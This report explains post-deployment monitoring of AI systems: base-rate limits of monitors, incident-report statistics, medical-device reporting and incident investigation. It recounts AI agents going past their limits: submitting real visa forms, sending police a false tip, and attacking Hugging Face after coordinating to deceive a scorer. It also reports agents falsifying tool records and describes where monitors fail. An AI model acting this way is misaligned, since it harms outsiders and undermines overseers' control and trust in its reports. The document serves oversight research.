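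| Application builder | Its own instructions, tools and logs, often for several airlines | How the developer trained the model; what happens after the conversation |
| Deployer (the airline) | Its customers' conversations, refund claims and complaints | Why the model answers as it does; whether other airlines have the same fault |
| User | Their own conversation and its consequences | Other people's conversations; often, that the answer was wrong |

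The airline may therefore know that an answer cost a passenger money, while the developer can see similar answers at 40 other companies without knowing that they did harm. Participants in the NIST workshops did not know what information should pass up and down this chain, or when. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop propose in *Position* that governments collect and connect information on where companies integrate models, how people use the applications, and what incidents and wider effects follow. Connecting these records would make it easier to trace a harm to a model, but companies would have to share them first.

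Companies often cannot share logs of what their AI agents do. Rao and colleagues cite research showing that these logs may contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also rule out sharing. Even with names removed, the times and details of an agent's actions can identify its user. One compromise is to report only patterns across many conversations, as Anthropic does with a tool called Clio, but this loses detail. Clio's developers acknowledge that it cannot establish what a user intended, so it may not be able to distinguish a novelist asking about poisons from someone planning to use them.

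Some contracts forbid the developer from storing any conversations. The developer may still be able to run an automatic check as each conversation passes through its servers, but it cannot search old conversations after learning of a new kind of failure. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts for break-ins only because it had kept them. Employers similarly have no record of how their staff use AI services through personal accounts.

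When a developer releases a model's weights, it cannot monitor the copies that people run on their own computers, because those copies send nothing back. Each deployer can keep logs, but no central party can compare them. Users can also retrain the model, for instance to produce child sexual abuse material, and one workshop participant said that many organisations do not monitor for this. The developer has to rely on outside reports, material people publish and tests of its own copy, which may differ considerably from the versions in use.

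### How much to inspect

People can read a few hundred conversations a week. An automatic monitor, often another AI model, can check every conversation, but it will raise false alarms. When the behaviour it looks for is rare, nearly all of its flags may be false.

Suppose the behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, and the monitor detects 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other sessions. Ten million sessions contain 100 real cases, of which the monitor flags 90 and misses 10. It also flags 0.1% of the remaining 9,999,900 sessions, or about 10,000. Only 90 of its roughly 10,090 flags are real, which is 0.9%. In general, if r is the rate of the behaviour, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

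share of flags that are real = r × d / [r × d + (1 − r) × f]

The monitor classifies 99.9% of sessions correctly, but more than 99% of its flags are wrong. This is the base-rate problem. Sessions without the behaviour are so much more common than sessions with it that wrongly flagging even a tiny fraction of them produces most of the flags.

Rates this low do occur in practice. Anthropic's monitoring of its model Claude Mythos Preview found that the model circumvented restrictions in fewer than 1 in 10,000 completions and transferred data without authorisation in fewer than 1 in 500,000. These figures come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of the company's safety report on the model. A completion is a single response, so the rates per session would be higher.

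Catching more of the real cases barely raises the share of flags that are correct. If the monitor caught all 100 cases, that share would rise only from 0.9% to 1%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% instead would raise it to 8%. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 sessions in a million.

Narrowing the search is often easier. Suppose the behaviour is the misuse of an administrator's password, and only 1% of sessions give the agent access to one, so all 100 cases are among 100,000 sessions. The same monitor, restricted to those sessions, would correctly flag 90 cases and raise about 100 false alarms, so 47% of its flags would be real. But the operator has to know which sessions those are. The first search in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) missed one of the four break-ins because it left out some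 transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access.

False alarms also make it hard to see changes in the number of real cases. If real cases doubled from 100 to 200, the monitor would flag about 10,180 sessions instead of 10,090. A count of that size varies by about 100 from one period to the next by chance, so a chart of total flags would show nothing unusual. To detect the increase, the operator has to have someone review the flags and then track the confirmed cases.

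Measuring the detection rate takes a separate effort, because the missed cases are among the sessions that nobody flagged. The example has 10 missed cases in almost 10 million unflagged sessions, so a random sample of 10,000 of those sessions would have about a 1% chance of including one. Operators can instead plant known examples and count how many the monitor catches. If it catches 90 out of 100, the true detection rate for examples of that kind is probably between 82% and 95%. The result is much weaker evidence about cases that do not resemble the planted ones.

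### Who reviews the flags

Reviewing 10,090 flags at five minutes each would take one person about 21 working weeks. The reviewer would also see more than 100 false alarms for every real case, and could easily start dismissing flags out of habit. Kasneci and Kasneci warn that human review can exist in name only when reviewers lack the time, evidence or authority to intervene.

A common solution is to add a second, slower and more careful automatic check. Suppose it keeps 90% of the real flags and 2% of the false ones. People then receive 81 real flags and about 200 false ones, which they can read in three days. But the two checks together detect only 81% of real cases, down from 90% with the first check alone, which weakens any claim based on a clean record.

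Anthropic's larger search for break-ins worked in two stages like this, with a filter that passed about 2% of the transcripts to Claude. The second stage cannot recover a case that the filter discarded. Using Claude to review Claude is also risky, because a model may misread a situation in the same way as the model it is checking. If two checks tend to miss the same cases, planted examples will reveal this only if they include such cases. Having people read a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared would be a more independent check, though very rare behaviour would require a large sample.

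The reviewers' position in the company also matters. Participants in the NIST workshops asked how far to trust a company's monitoring of itself. Developers have better access to their own agents than anyone else, yet an outside review in 2026 found gaps in a leading AI lab's monitoring of its internal agents.

### What triggers action

Participants also told Rao and colleagues that it was unclear what to do after a monitor detected an anomaly. They wanted thresholds for starting a review or a correction. An operator can set these in advance, which also makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result. For example, the operator might suspend the system after one confirmed case of a serious behaviour, but act on a more common fault only when its confirmed rate passes a set level.

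Some actions must be stopped before a person can review them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published in August 2026, describes an automatic check that runs during model testing. If the model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the check blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Separate monitors, which search stored transcripts afterwards, found no case of a model breaking out of the company's own isolated test environment. They did find configuration errors that models had used, but none of these compromised an outside system.

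Blocking an action can prevent harm that a later search could only discover, but each false alarm interrupts legitimate work. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, automatic blocking would end 10,000 of every 10 million harmless tasks. That may be acceptable if the blocked action is a payment or the deletion of a database, but excessive if it is a slightly odd sentence. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend that agents take low-risk actions automatically, ask a person to confirm medium-risk ones and obtain independent verification for high-risk ones.

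### Event, detection and notification in Anthropic's October disclosure

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published the cases of unintended behaviour that it had found in its evaluations and internal use. Some cases involved sensitive forms or restricted data. In others, Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or used link-shortening services to get around the limits of its own web tool. Two of the cases involved forms on live government websites.

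*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an incident in which a model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa application. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete applications in May and August, and the department processed none of them.

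In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, it submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the page contained no description of a perpetrator.

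ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) gives the dates for the police tip, but the dates for the visa applications are less exact.

| | False police tip | Visa applications |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 18 July | May and August |
| Detection by Anthropic | 28 September | By 9 October; Hoefer gives no date |
| Notification of the agency | 7 October | By 9 October |
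| Public disclosure | 9 October | 9 October |

The Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Of the 81 days between the tip and the notification, 72 passed before Anthropic noticed the tip and another 9 before it told the police. A faster reporting procedure could have shortened the delay by nine days at most. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 72, because a legal deadline that starts when a company discovers an event would not yet have applied. Companies may also have to keep records for months, since one that deleted its transcripts after 30 days would no longer have had the tip by day 72.

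The visa applications continued in August, which suggests that nobody had noticed the ones from May, or that whatever Anthropic did about them did not work.

The police could not have reported the false tip themselves, because their system had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of it only from Anthropic. A monitor that looked for broken instructions might have missed it too. ABC News reports that Anthropic had forbidden Claude to sign in anywhere, open accounts, buy anything, give personal data or make destructive submissions, but had not ruled out submitting forms. To catch the tip, a monitor would have needed a broader description of the behaviour, such as sending false information to a real organisation.

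Anthropic describes most of the October cases as "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. This suggests first checking what an agent does just after a page fails to load or a site refuses access. Sessions with these failures are a small part of the total, so a monitor restricted to them would raise fewer false alarms. It would probably have caught the visa applications, but it might have missed the police tip, since nothing seems to have blocked the model in that case.

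Anthropic has changed its training to make such behaviour less likely. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these". Anthropic could test this by planting cases for its monitors to catch. If it planted 60 and the monitors caught every one, it could say with 95% confidence, by the rule of three, that they miss no more than 5% of cases like the planted ones.

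## Reading incident reports and incident counts

Operators learn about many failures only because somebody tells them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A count of such reports is hard to interpret because it depends on how many people use a system and how readily they report, as well as how often the system fails.

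### How a harm becomes a report

Suppose an airline's chatbot invents refund rules and 1,000 passengers lose money because of it. A passenger's loss enters a public record only if the passenger notices the error, links it to an AI system, knows where to report it and chooses to do so. The percentages below are invented, but they show how unrecorded cases add up over these four steps.

| Step | Share who take it | Passengers left | Why the others drop out |
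|---|---|---|---|
| Notices that the answer was wrong | 50% | 500 | They assume they misread the rule |
| Links the error to an AI system | 40% | 200 | They blame an employee or the airline's policy |
| Knows where to report it | 20% | 40 | They know only the airline's complaints address |
| Chooses to report it | 25% | 10 | They don't think it is worth the time |

The record would contain 1% of the harms. If a news story about the chatbot doubled the last two percentages, the count would quadruple to 40 passenger reports, even though the chatbot had not changed.

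*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes further losses after this point. For a harm to be counted, a record of it has to survive, a database has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit the database's definition. Sudden, dramatic harms to English-speaking people who complain publicly are the most likely to be counted. At the other extreme is the paper's hypothetical credit-scoring model, which penalises people in certain postcodes of a non-English-speaking country. No single applicant has the resources to pursue a claim, no journalist covers the story, and nobody has formally identified the pattern by the time the lender replaces the model.

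Reporting systems can capture most events when the events are obvious and people know whom to tell. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft in the United States reach the aviation regulator's reporting systems. Most of these reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute.

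Companies may also have reasons not to report incidents. Wei and Heim note that a voluntary system meant for learning will not work well if those who report to it expect fines. They found that few systems in other industries try to serve both learning and punishment. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that New York's new law on advanced AI gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting, and recommends making reports less burdensome to file.

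### Who collects the reports

Volunteers submit news articles, court filings and other documents to the AI Incident Database, a public collection, and editors review them. Mengesha and colleagues found that 123 named contributors had supplied 84% of its 5,866 submissions. Most of these contributors submit incidents they read about in the news, so the database largely reflects what they read.

In the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software groups news articles about the same event, and an AI model classifies each group as an incident, a hazard or neither. This automation makes the monitor much larger but less selective. In September 2026 its entries included one on a warning by China's security minister about foreign spies using AI, and two from the same day about AI company leaders agreeing to slow development. The software can treat articles published more than four days apart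 as separate events, although coverage of one incident often continues for months.

Even the OECD monitor's total is unstable. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry was dated 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 in a copy of the page with entries up to 16 September.

Companies can publish figures that no outside database could collect. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had roughly 850 million weekly users that December, so the same rate would be nearly 1.3 million people a week. But companies decide what to measure and publish, and outsiders usually cannot check the figures.

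Mandatory filing removes part of that choice. But the laws on general-purpose models cover only certain serious events, and Mengesha and colleagues found no requirement in the EU, California or New York to publish the reports. More information is public about medical devices. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of products that use AI (*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, Tuoi Tre News, 2026).

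Users could also report directly to a body that collects complaints about a single AI system. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) write in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that they know of no public reporting mechanism of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

| Source | Recent count | What it is good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Entries numbered up to 1,618 by the end of July 2026 | Detailed examples that editors have checked | Depends on what contributors read and editors research |
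| OECD monitor | About 17,000 to 17,600 incidents and hazards in September 2026 | Broad, fast coverage of the news | Duplicates, warnings and general articles |
| User reporting | No mainstream public system for AI | Problems that nobody thought to test for | Misses harms that users cannot recognise |
| Company disclosure | No common total; OpenAI published six reports in September 2026 | Internal incidents and figures on use | The company selects what to disclose |
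| Mandatory filing | At least 1,401 FDA reports on AI devices; no public total for general-purpose models | Cases that a company might prefer not to publish | Narrow definitions and often no publication |

These counts cannot be ranked or added together because each source defines incidents differently and the same event may appear in several sources.

### Why raw counts mislead

The AI Incident Database recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). This is a rise of 55%, but it does not establish that AI became more dangerous. The number of reports is the product of three quantities:

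reports = amount of use × harms per use × share of harms reported

The same rise in reports can accompany a fall or a rise in harms per use, depending on what share of harms people report. If reports rise by 50% while use doubles, and people report the same share of harms as before, harms per use fall by 25%, because 1.5/2 = 0.75. If publicity has doubled that share, harms per use fall by 62.5%. If the share has halved, they rise by 50%.

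Mengesha and colleagues identify four problems with raw counts. The first is that analysts count different things. In the AI Incident Database, Discord's wrongful banning of more than 8,000 users counts as one incident, while two delivery robots hitting bus shelters in Chicago on different days count as two. Mengesha and colleagues recommend stating in advance who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count and over what period.

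Their second problem is that a higher count can reflect either a more harmful system or a more widely used one, so they estimate harm and use separately. The third is treating missing data as evidence that no harm occurred. When the plausible range for an estimate spans more than a factor of 100, they recommend giving no estimate.

The fourth problem is that reporting bias distorts absolute numbers. Comparing two periods helps if the bias stays the same, because a database that records 5% of harms in both years will still show the right trend. But the bias can change quickly. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2025), the AI Incident Database added 101 entries between August and October 2025. It added 108 in the next three months that Atherton covered, then 109, and then 148 between May and July 2026. Atherton warns in the August 2026 roundup against reading the clusters in the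 latest batch as measures of how often harm occurred. At least 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports about its election and then searched for earlier cases. Some other entries describe events from as early as 2020.

Counts for past years also change. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the database is continuously updated, including for earlier years. An analyst who compares two years should therefore record the download date and allow the same amount of time for late reports to arrive for each year.

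Mengesha and colleagues tested their approach on chatbots and self-harm. They asked in how many conversations a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when a US user sought support for them. Matching entries in the OECD monitor rose from 8 in 2024 to 77 in 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025.

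The AI Incident Database had 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, but one of the 12 covered OpenAI's statement about its users and another covered harmful chatbot characters on several platforms. Mainly because of these two entries, the estimated number of harmful conversations rose from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025.

For a better estimate, they multiplied the number of US chatbot users by OpenAI's 0.15%, and then by the share of poor replies in OpenAI's own tests. That share was about 60% until July 2025 and had fallen to about 8% by October.

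| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a harmful reply | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

Total harm rose while harm per conversation fell, a pattern Mengesha and colleagues call "mitigating". After allowing for uncertainty, they give this pattern a weight of 59%, compared with 32% for "unclassifiable" and 10% for "escalating", in which both total harm and harm per conversation rise.

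The fall depends entirely on OpenAI's test results, because the same estimate of users is used to calculate both the harm and the exposure. Mengesha and colleagues also assume that other companies' chatbots improved at the same pace. OpenAI ran its tests on deliberately challenging conversations, so the absolute numbers of harmful replies are probably too high. The direction of the trend is more credible, at least for ChatGPT.

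### Finding a signal without knowing the amount of use

Drug regulators often lack a denominator too, because they receive reports of suspected side effects without knowing how many people took the drug. They therefore check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about that drug. The same method would work for AI systems if a single body collected reports about many of them.

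Suppose such a body has 1,000 reports about System A, and 40 of them describe a particular harm, such as dangerous medical advice. Among 10,000 reports about all other systems, 100 describe that harm.

| | Reports of this harm | Reports of other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
| All other systems | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The reporting odds ratio compares the odds that a report concerns this harm:

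reporting odds ratio = (40/960) / (100/9,900) ≈ 4.1

A ratio of 1 would mean the harm is equally common in reports about System A and reports about other systems. The standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is √(1/40 + 1/960 + 1/100 + 1/9,900) ≈ 0.19, and most of it comes from the two smallest counts, 40 and 100. Dividing and multiplying 4.1 by e^(1.96 × 0.19), about 1.45, gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 6.0. A simpler measure, the proportional reporting ratio, divides the harm's 4% share of System A's reports by its 1% share of the other reports, which gives 4.0.

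The method works without usage figures because the amount of use affects both numbers in a system's row. If System A had twice as many users, it would have about 80 reports of this harm and 1,920 of others, and the ratio would stay the same. The ratio would also stay the same if System A's users were twice as likely to report any kind of harm.

Publicity about one harm does not cancel out in this way. If news coverage had doubled System A's reports of dangerous medical advice, only 20 of the 40 would have arrived without it. The ratio would then be (20/960) / (100/9,900), or about 2.1, with an interval of 1.3 to 3.3, so the signal would be weaker but would not disappear. Publicity would need to have quadrupled the reports to explain the whole difference.

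Reports of unrelated problems can hide a signal. If a billing error led to 1,000 extra complaints about System A, its reporting odds ratio for dangerous medical advice would fall from 4.1 to 2.0, even though the advice had not changed. Conversely, a system with very few other faults could have a high ratio for a harm that is no more common than in other systems. A ratio of 4.1 therefore does not mean that System A is four times as dangerous.

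Chance also produces signals when analysts make many comparisons. Comparing 50 systems on 20 types of harm produces 1,000 ratios. Even if no system differed from the rest, about 25 of the intervals would lie entirely above 1. A common rule in drug safety therefore requires at least three reports, a proportional reporting ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how far the counts depart from chance) of at least 4. System A easily meets all three conditions.

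A signal justifies an investigation, not a finding of cause. Investigators would read the 40 reports, remove duplicates, check that System A was involved and ask its provider for logs and usage figures. *Investigating the Detection of Adverse Drug Events in a UK General Practice* (2013) applied both ratios to the FDA's drug reports, about half of which lacked the patient's age, sex or event date, and to the records of 69,616 patients at British GP surgeries. Staff at the surgeries had to record every visit, so the data also covered patients who took a drug and had no problem. An AI provider's logs could likewise cover uses that led to no incident.

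### Collecting reports from users

Aggregated individual reporting would provide the kind of data that signal detection requires. In the proposal by Dai and colleagues, anyone affected by a particular AI system could report a bad experience. An administrator would combine the reports over time, and certain patterns would lead to action. The administrator could be the developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outside body such as a regulator or charity.

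Dai and colleagues model their proposal on VAERS, the US system for reporting health problems after vaccination. When reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, appeared unusually often after COVID-19 vaccination, the pattern warranted further research and notifying the people affected. Dai and colleagues suggest that a hospital could similarly collect staff reports about AI software that writes up medical appointments. If the reports showed that the software often made mistakes with medicines taken on a schedule, the hospital could warn its doctors and inform the developer.

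Users' complaints about GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025 worked like an informal version of this system, but they spread partly because the posts were entertaining. A formal system could collect reports of faults that are dull to read about or affect only a small group.

It could also reveal patterns that no individual can see. A person refused a loan cannot tell from one decision whether the bank's algorithm discriminates, but reports from many applicants might show that one group is refused more often. People who suspect discrimination may be more likely to report it, though, so the administrator would have to compare the reports with the bank's full record of decisions.

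Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that governments could start reporting systems on a small scale and expand them without a large new agency. If the systems succeed, sorting the reports will also become a problem. *MADE* (2026), which presents a set of medical device reports for testing automatic classification, warns that software may miss rare but severe events and that people may word their reports to influence how the software classifies them.

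### AI medical devices in the FDA's database

MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, is a useful test of what mandatory reporting can achieve. Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain events, while doctors and patients may report them voluntarily. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 823 AI devices to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023.

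Babic and colleagues attribute more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices. The equivalent figure for devices without AI is about 85%. But the four largest product types in their own breakdown account for only 82% of the reports, which implies that the 98% figure is too high. A blood glucose monitor and a laboratory system that identifies microbes together account for 63%. These two products may be less reliable than other devices, more widely used, or made by companies that report more conscientiously. The data are not enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

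Much of the basic information is missing. None of the 943 reports gives the location of the event, so nobody can check whether the device works worse at some hospitals than at others. The date is missing from 32% of the reports, compared with 22% for medical devices in general, and without it an investigator cannot tell which software version was running. The reporter's occupation is missing from 30%, compared with 13% for medical devices in general.

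The categories can also mislead. Two reports are classified as deaths, but the text of both describes the death as unrelated to the device. In another case, a company reported an injury after a heart analysis missed a patient's disease, then traced the error to a human analyst. A platform for monitoring hospital patients had only two reports, but both described failures to send emergency alerts, which may deserve more attention than hundreds of minor faults.

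Individual reports cannot capture some AI failures. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that predicts an 80% chance of disease for each of 100 patients, only 30 of whom have it. No single prediction is clearly wrong, because some patients with an 80% chance of disease will not have it. The fault appears only when somebody compares all 100 predictions with the diagnoses.

Later studies have found the same scarcity of reports. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) searched for reports in MAUDE and for safety notices in 18 European countries. They found neither for 826 of 903 AI devices. Yet 22 of those 826 had been recalled, just over half of the 43 recalled devices in the study. The researchers matched records by device and manufacturer names, so they may have missed some. Even so, an absence of reports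 is poor evidence that a device has no problems.

Most reports about AI devices may also have little to do with the AI. Reuters counted 1,401 reports, of which at least 115 mentioned software, algorithms or programming. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, where 16% of the reports described actual harm and 4% described near misses.

The TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations, illustrates how hard it is to interpret an increase in incident reports. The FDA received eight reports about the system in its first three years or so on the market. The manufacturer added AI in 2021, and by November 2025 the FDA had received at least 100 more, including at least 10 injuries. Reports rose from fewer than three a year to about 25.

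Use would need to have grown about ninefold to explain this increase by itself. That is possible for a new product, but Reuters doesn't give the number of operations. Surgeons may also have reported more readily after the AI was added, and the manufacturer may have changed other parts of the system. The current owner says that there is no credible evidence of a causal link, and that the reports show only that TruDi was in use when something went wrong. The increase is a good reason to obtain the number of operations and examine the software, but it does not establish that the AI injured anyone.

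Medical device reports have the same problems. *Federated Bayesian Surveillance of Mechanical Thrombectomy Adverse Events* (2026) uses 8,617 MAUDE reports on devices that remove blood clots, and treats its results only as relative rankings because the number of procedures is unknown and manufacturers differ in how readily they report. *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2015) uses reports as a lower bound on the number of events. This is reasonable when the events are confirmed and distinct, but duplicates and wrongly attributed injuries can push the count above the true number.

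### Using incident reports to judge monitoring

Researchers also use incident databases to judge whether companies monitor their systems. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database. They kept incidents from 2020 to 2026 and removed scams, misinformation, copyright disputes and other cases they considered less relevant, which left 480. They then searched the reports and associated data for keywords and other signs that companies had followed nine provisions from the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US framework.

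The study found no evidence of the monitoring described in the AI Act for 77.1% of the incidents. Companies' own monitoring detected only 24 incidents, or 5%. Of those 24, 87.5% fully or partly met the Act's monitoring provision by the study's measure, compared with 5.3% of the incidents that outsiders detected.

The 77.1% is weak evidence about how many companies monitor their systems. A journalist writing about a wrongful arrest has little reason to describe the software company's monitoring, and a keyword search cannot detect monitoring that the article doesn't mention. The sample also starts four years before the EU adopted the Act and includes incidents outside Europe, so many of the companies had no duty under the Act to monitor their systems at the time. Mumtaz and colleagues were more cautious about data protection law, classifying 92.2% of the 219 relevant incidents as having insufficient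 evidence.

The large difference between internal and external detection is partly a product of the method. Mumtaz and colleagues used how an incident came to light as one sign of whether the company had monitored its system, so an incident found by internal monitoring was likely to count as evidence of monitoring almost by definition. They acknowledge two other problems: the sample of 24 cases is small, and companies with good monitoring may be better run in general.

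They also point out that problems companies find and fix themselves often never become public, which could explain much of the 5%. In the cloud services study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, automatic monitors found 61.7% of the production incidents studied. The two studies cover different kinds of incident, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a database built from news reports will contain few of the failures that monitoring caught in time.

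## Investigating an incident to find its cause

A monitor's flag or a user's report can show that something went wrong, but the first explanation of why is often incomplete. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI first reported that the agents had wanted to steal the answers to their test. A month later, outside investigators concluded that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. The two motives require different fixes, because securing the answers would not stop agents from trying to learn how the scoring works.

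### The order of work

An investigator first preserves the records and contains the system, then rebuilds the timeline and checks that the records are complete and genuine. The investigator next tests rival explanations, applies a fix, and checks that the fix works before the system runs again. The law may require a report long before the investigation is finished.

The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 cover most of this work. They are meant for developers who train or test highly capable agents, which the US government now calls "super intelligence" agents.

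| Stage | Practices | Use in finding the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of the organisation and its staff | Fewer routes that an agent could have taken; agreed roles and severity levels |
| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Validating and securing the monitors | The first records, and grounds for trusting them |
| Respond | 5. Collecting, retaining and analysing evidence; 6. Mitigating and shutting down the activity | Preserved records; an end to the harm |
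| Recover | 7. Verifying and strengthening containment before resuming | A test of the fix |
| Report | 8. Coordinating with affected parties; 9. Notifying government; 10. Sharing information publicly | Evidence that only outsiders hold |

Preserving records and containing the system can conflict. Stopping an agent at once ends the harm but may erase unsaved temporary files. Leaving it running for staff to watch gives it time to do more damage or alter the records. If outsiders are at risk, containment should come first. A developer can avoid most of the conflict by copying logs to a place the agent cannot reach and building a way to cut the network connection while leaving the machine's contents intact. CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) reports that the agencies also want developers to write "shutdown policies" that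 settle in advance when to take a model or test offline.

Good preparation also leaves investigators with fewer explanations to consider. For example, the agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible. If every test starts on a fresh machine, investigators don't need to check whether an earlier agent left something behind. The agencies also recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI by the time OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the July attack.

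### Rebuilding the timeline

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest public account of the attack. In it, two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, reconstructed what the agents did between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness and retrieve a "flag", data that proves success. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

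| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start using unsanctioned message boards, according to OpenAI |
| 26 June | Agents are exchanging messages and gain administrator access to an internal OpenAI system |
| 8 July | OpenAI launches tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym; that evening one of them starts a new message board |
| 9–10 July | Agents on the board organise joint projects to deceive the automatic scorer |
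| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face takes off |
| 12 July | Many of the agents' runs end, and the attack subsides |

About 1,200 agents used the board during this period and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack.

The first of two missed chances in the timeline was the activity in May and June, which affected nobody outside OpenAI as far as the investigation describes. In announcing the ten practices, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as actions "with real-world impacts". A company that used this description to decide what to investigate could have ignored the earlier message boards. The wider definition in the practices themselves does not require harm to outsiders. It is better for this purpose because the July attack grew out of the same kind of contact between agents.

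The second was containment. OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its models were responsible, so the runs that ended on 12 July probably did not end because OpenAI was responding to the attack. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why so many runs stopped then.

### Checking whether the records are complete

The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They had a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, and they spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could ask for more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

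What the investigators could conclude depended on which transcripts they had. On the first two visits they had about 285, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the break-in. Such a set consists largely of attackers, so the investigators could not tell from it how many agents learned of the attack and stayed out. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts of agents that had interacted with the message board, whether or not they attacked anyone. The investigators could then calculate a participation rate. Of 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined.

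The wider set still leaves out the agents that never found the board. The experiment had tens of thousands of agents, and comparing those that found the board with similar ones that did not would help explain the behaviour.

To check for missing transcripts, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity. By the rule of three, even if they traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of the board's messages could have come from agents outside the set. The sample supports a figure above 95% only if at most one message was untraceable, because two would raise that limit above 5%.

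This check samples messages, so it can miss agents that wrote only a few. Suppose 60 agents were missing from the set and each had written five messages. Their 300 messages would be about 0.5% of the roughly 63,000 on the board, and a random sample of 100 would contain none of them 62% of the time. To find such agents, an investigator would have to list the names on the board and sample from that list.

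Most of the transcripts were also missing small parts of an agent's activity. Allowing for these gaps, the investigators estimate that they had a bit over 90% of what the agents did on the board. They found some communication outside the board too, which they believe was a small minority of the total.

### Checking whether the records are genuine

The investigators found some falsified tool records in about 7% of the transcripts, so the transcripts did not always show what the agent had done. All the cases they found were small and obvious. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but a good falsification is hard to notice, so the true share could be higher.

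Investigators cannot assume that an AI agent's logs are unfalsified, because the agent, unlike ordinary software, may have a reason to falsify them. The best safeguard is to compare each transcript with a record that the agent could not have changed, preferably one that another organisation holds. Hugging Face, for instance, counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis. Investigators should still treat that record with some caution, because the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems.

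### Using an AI model to read the evidence

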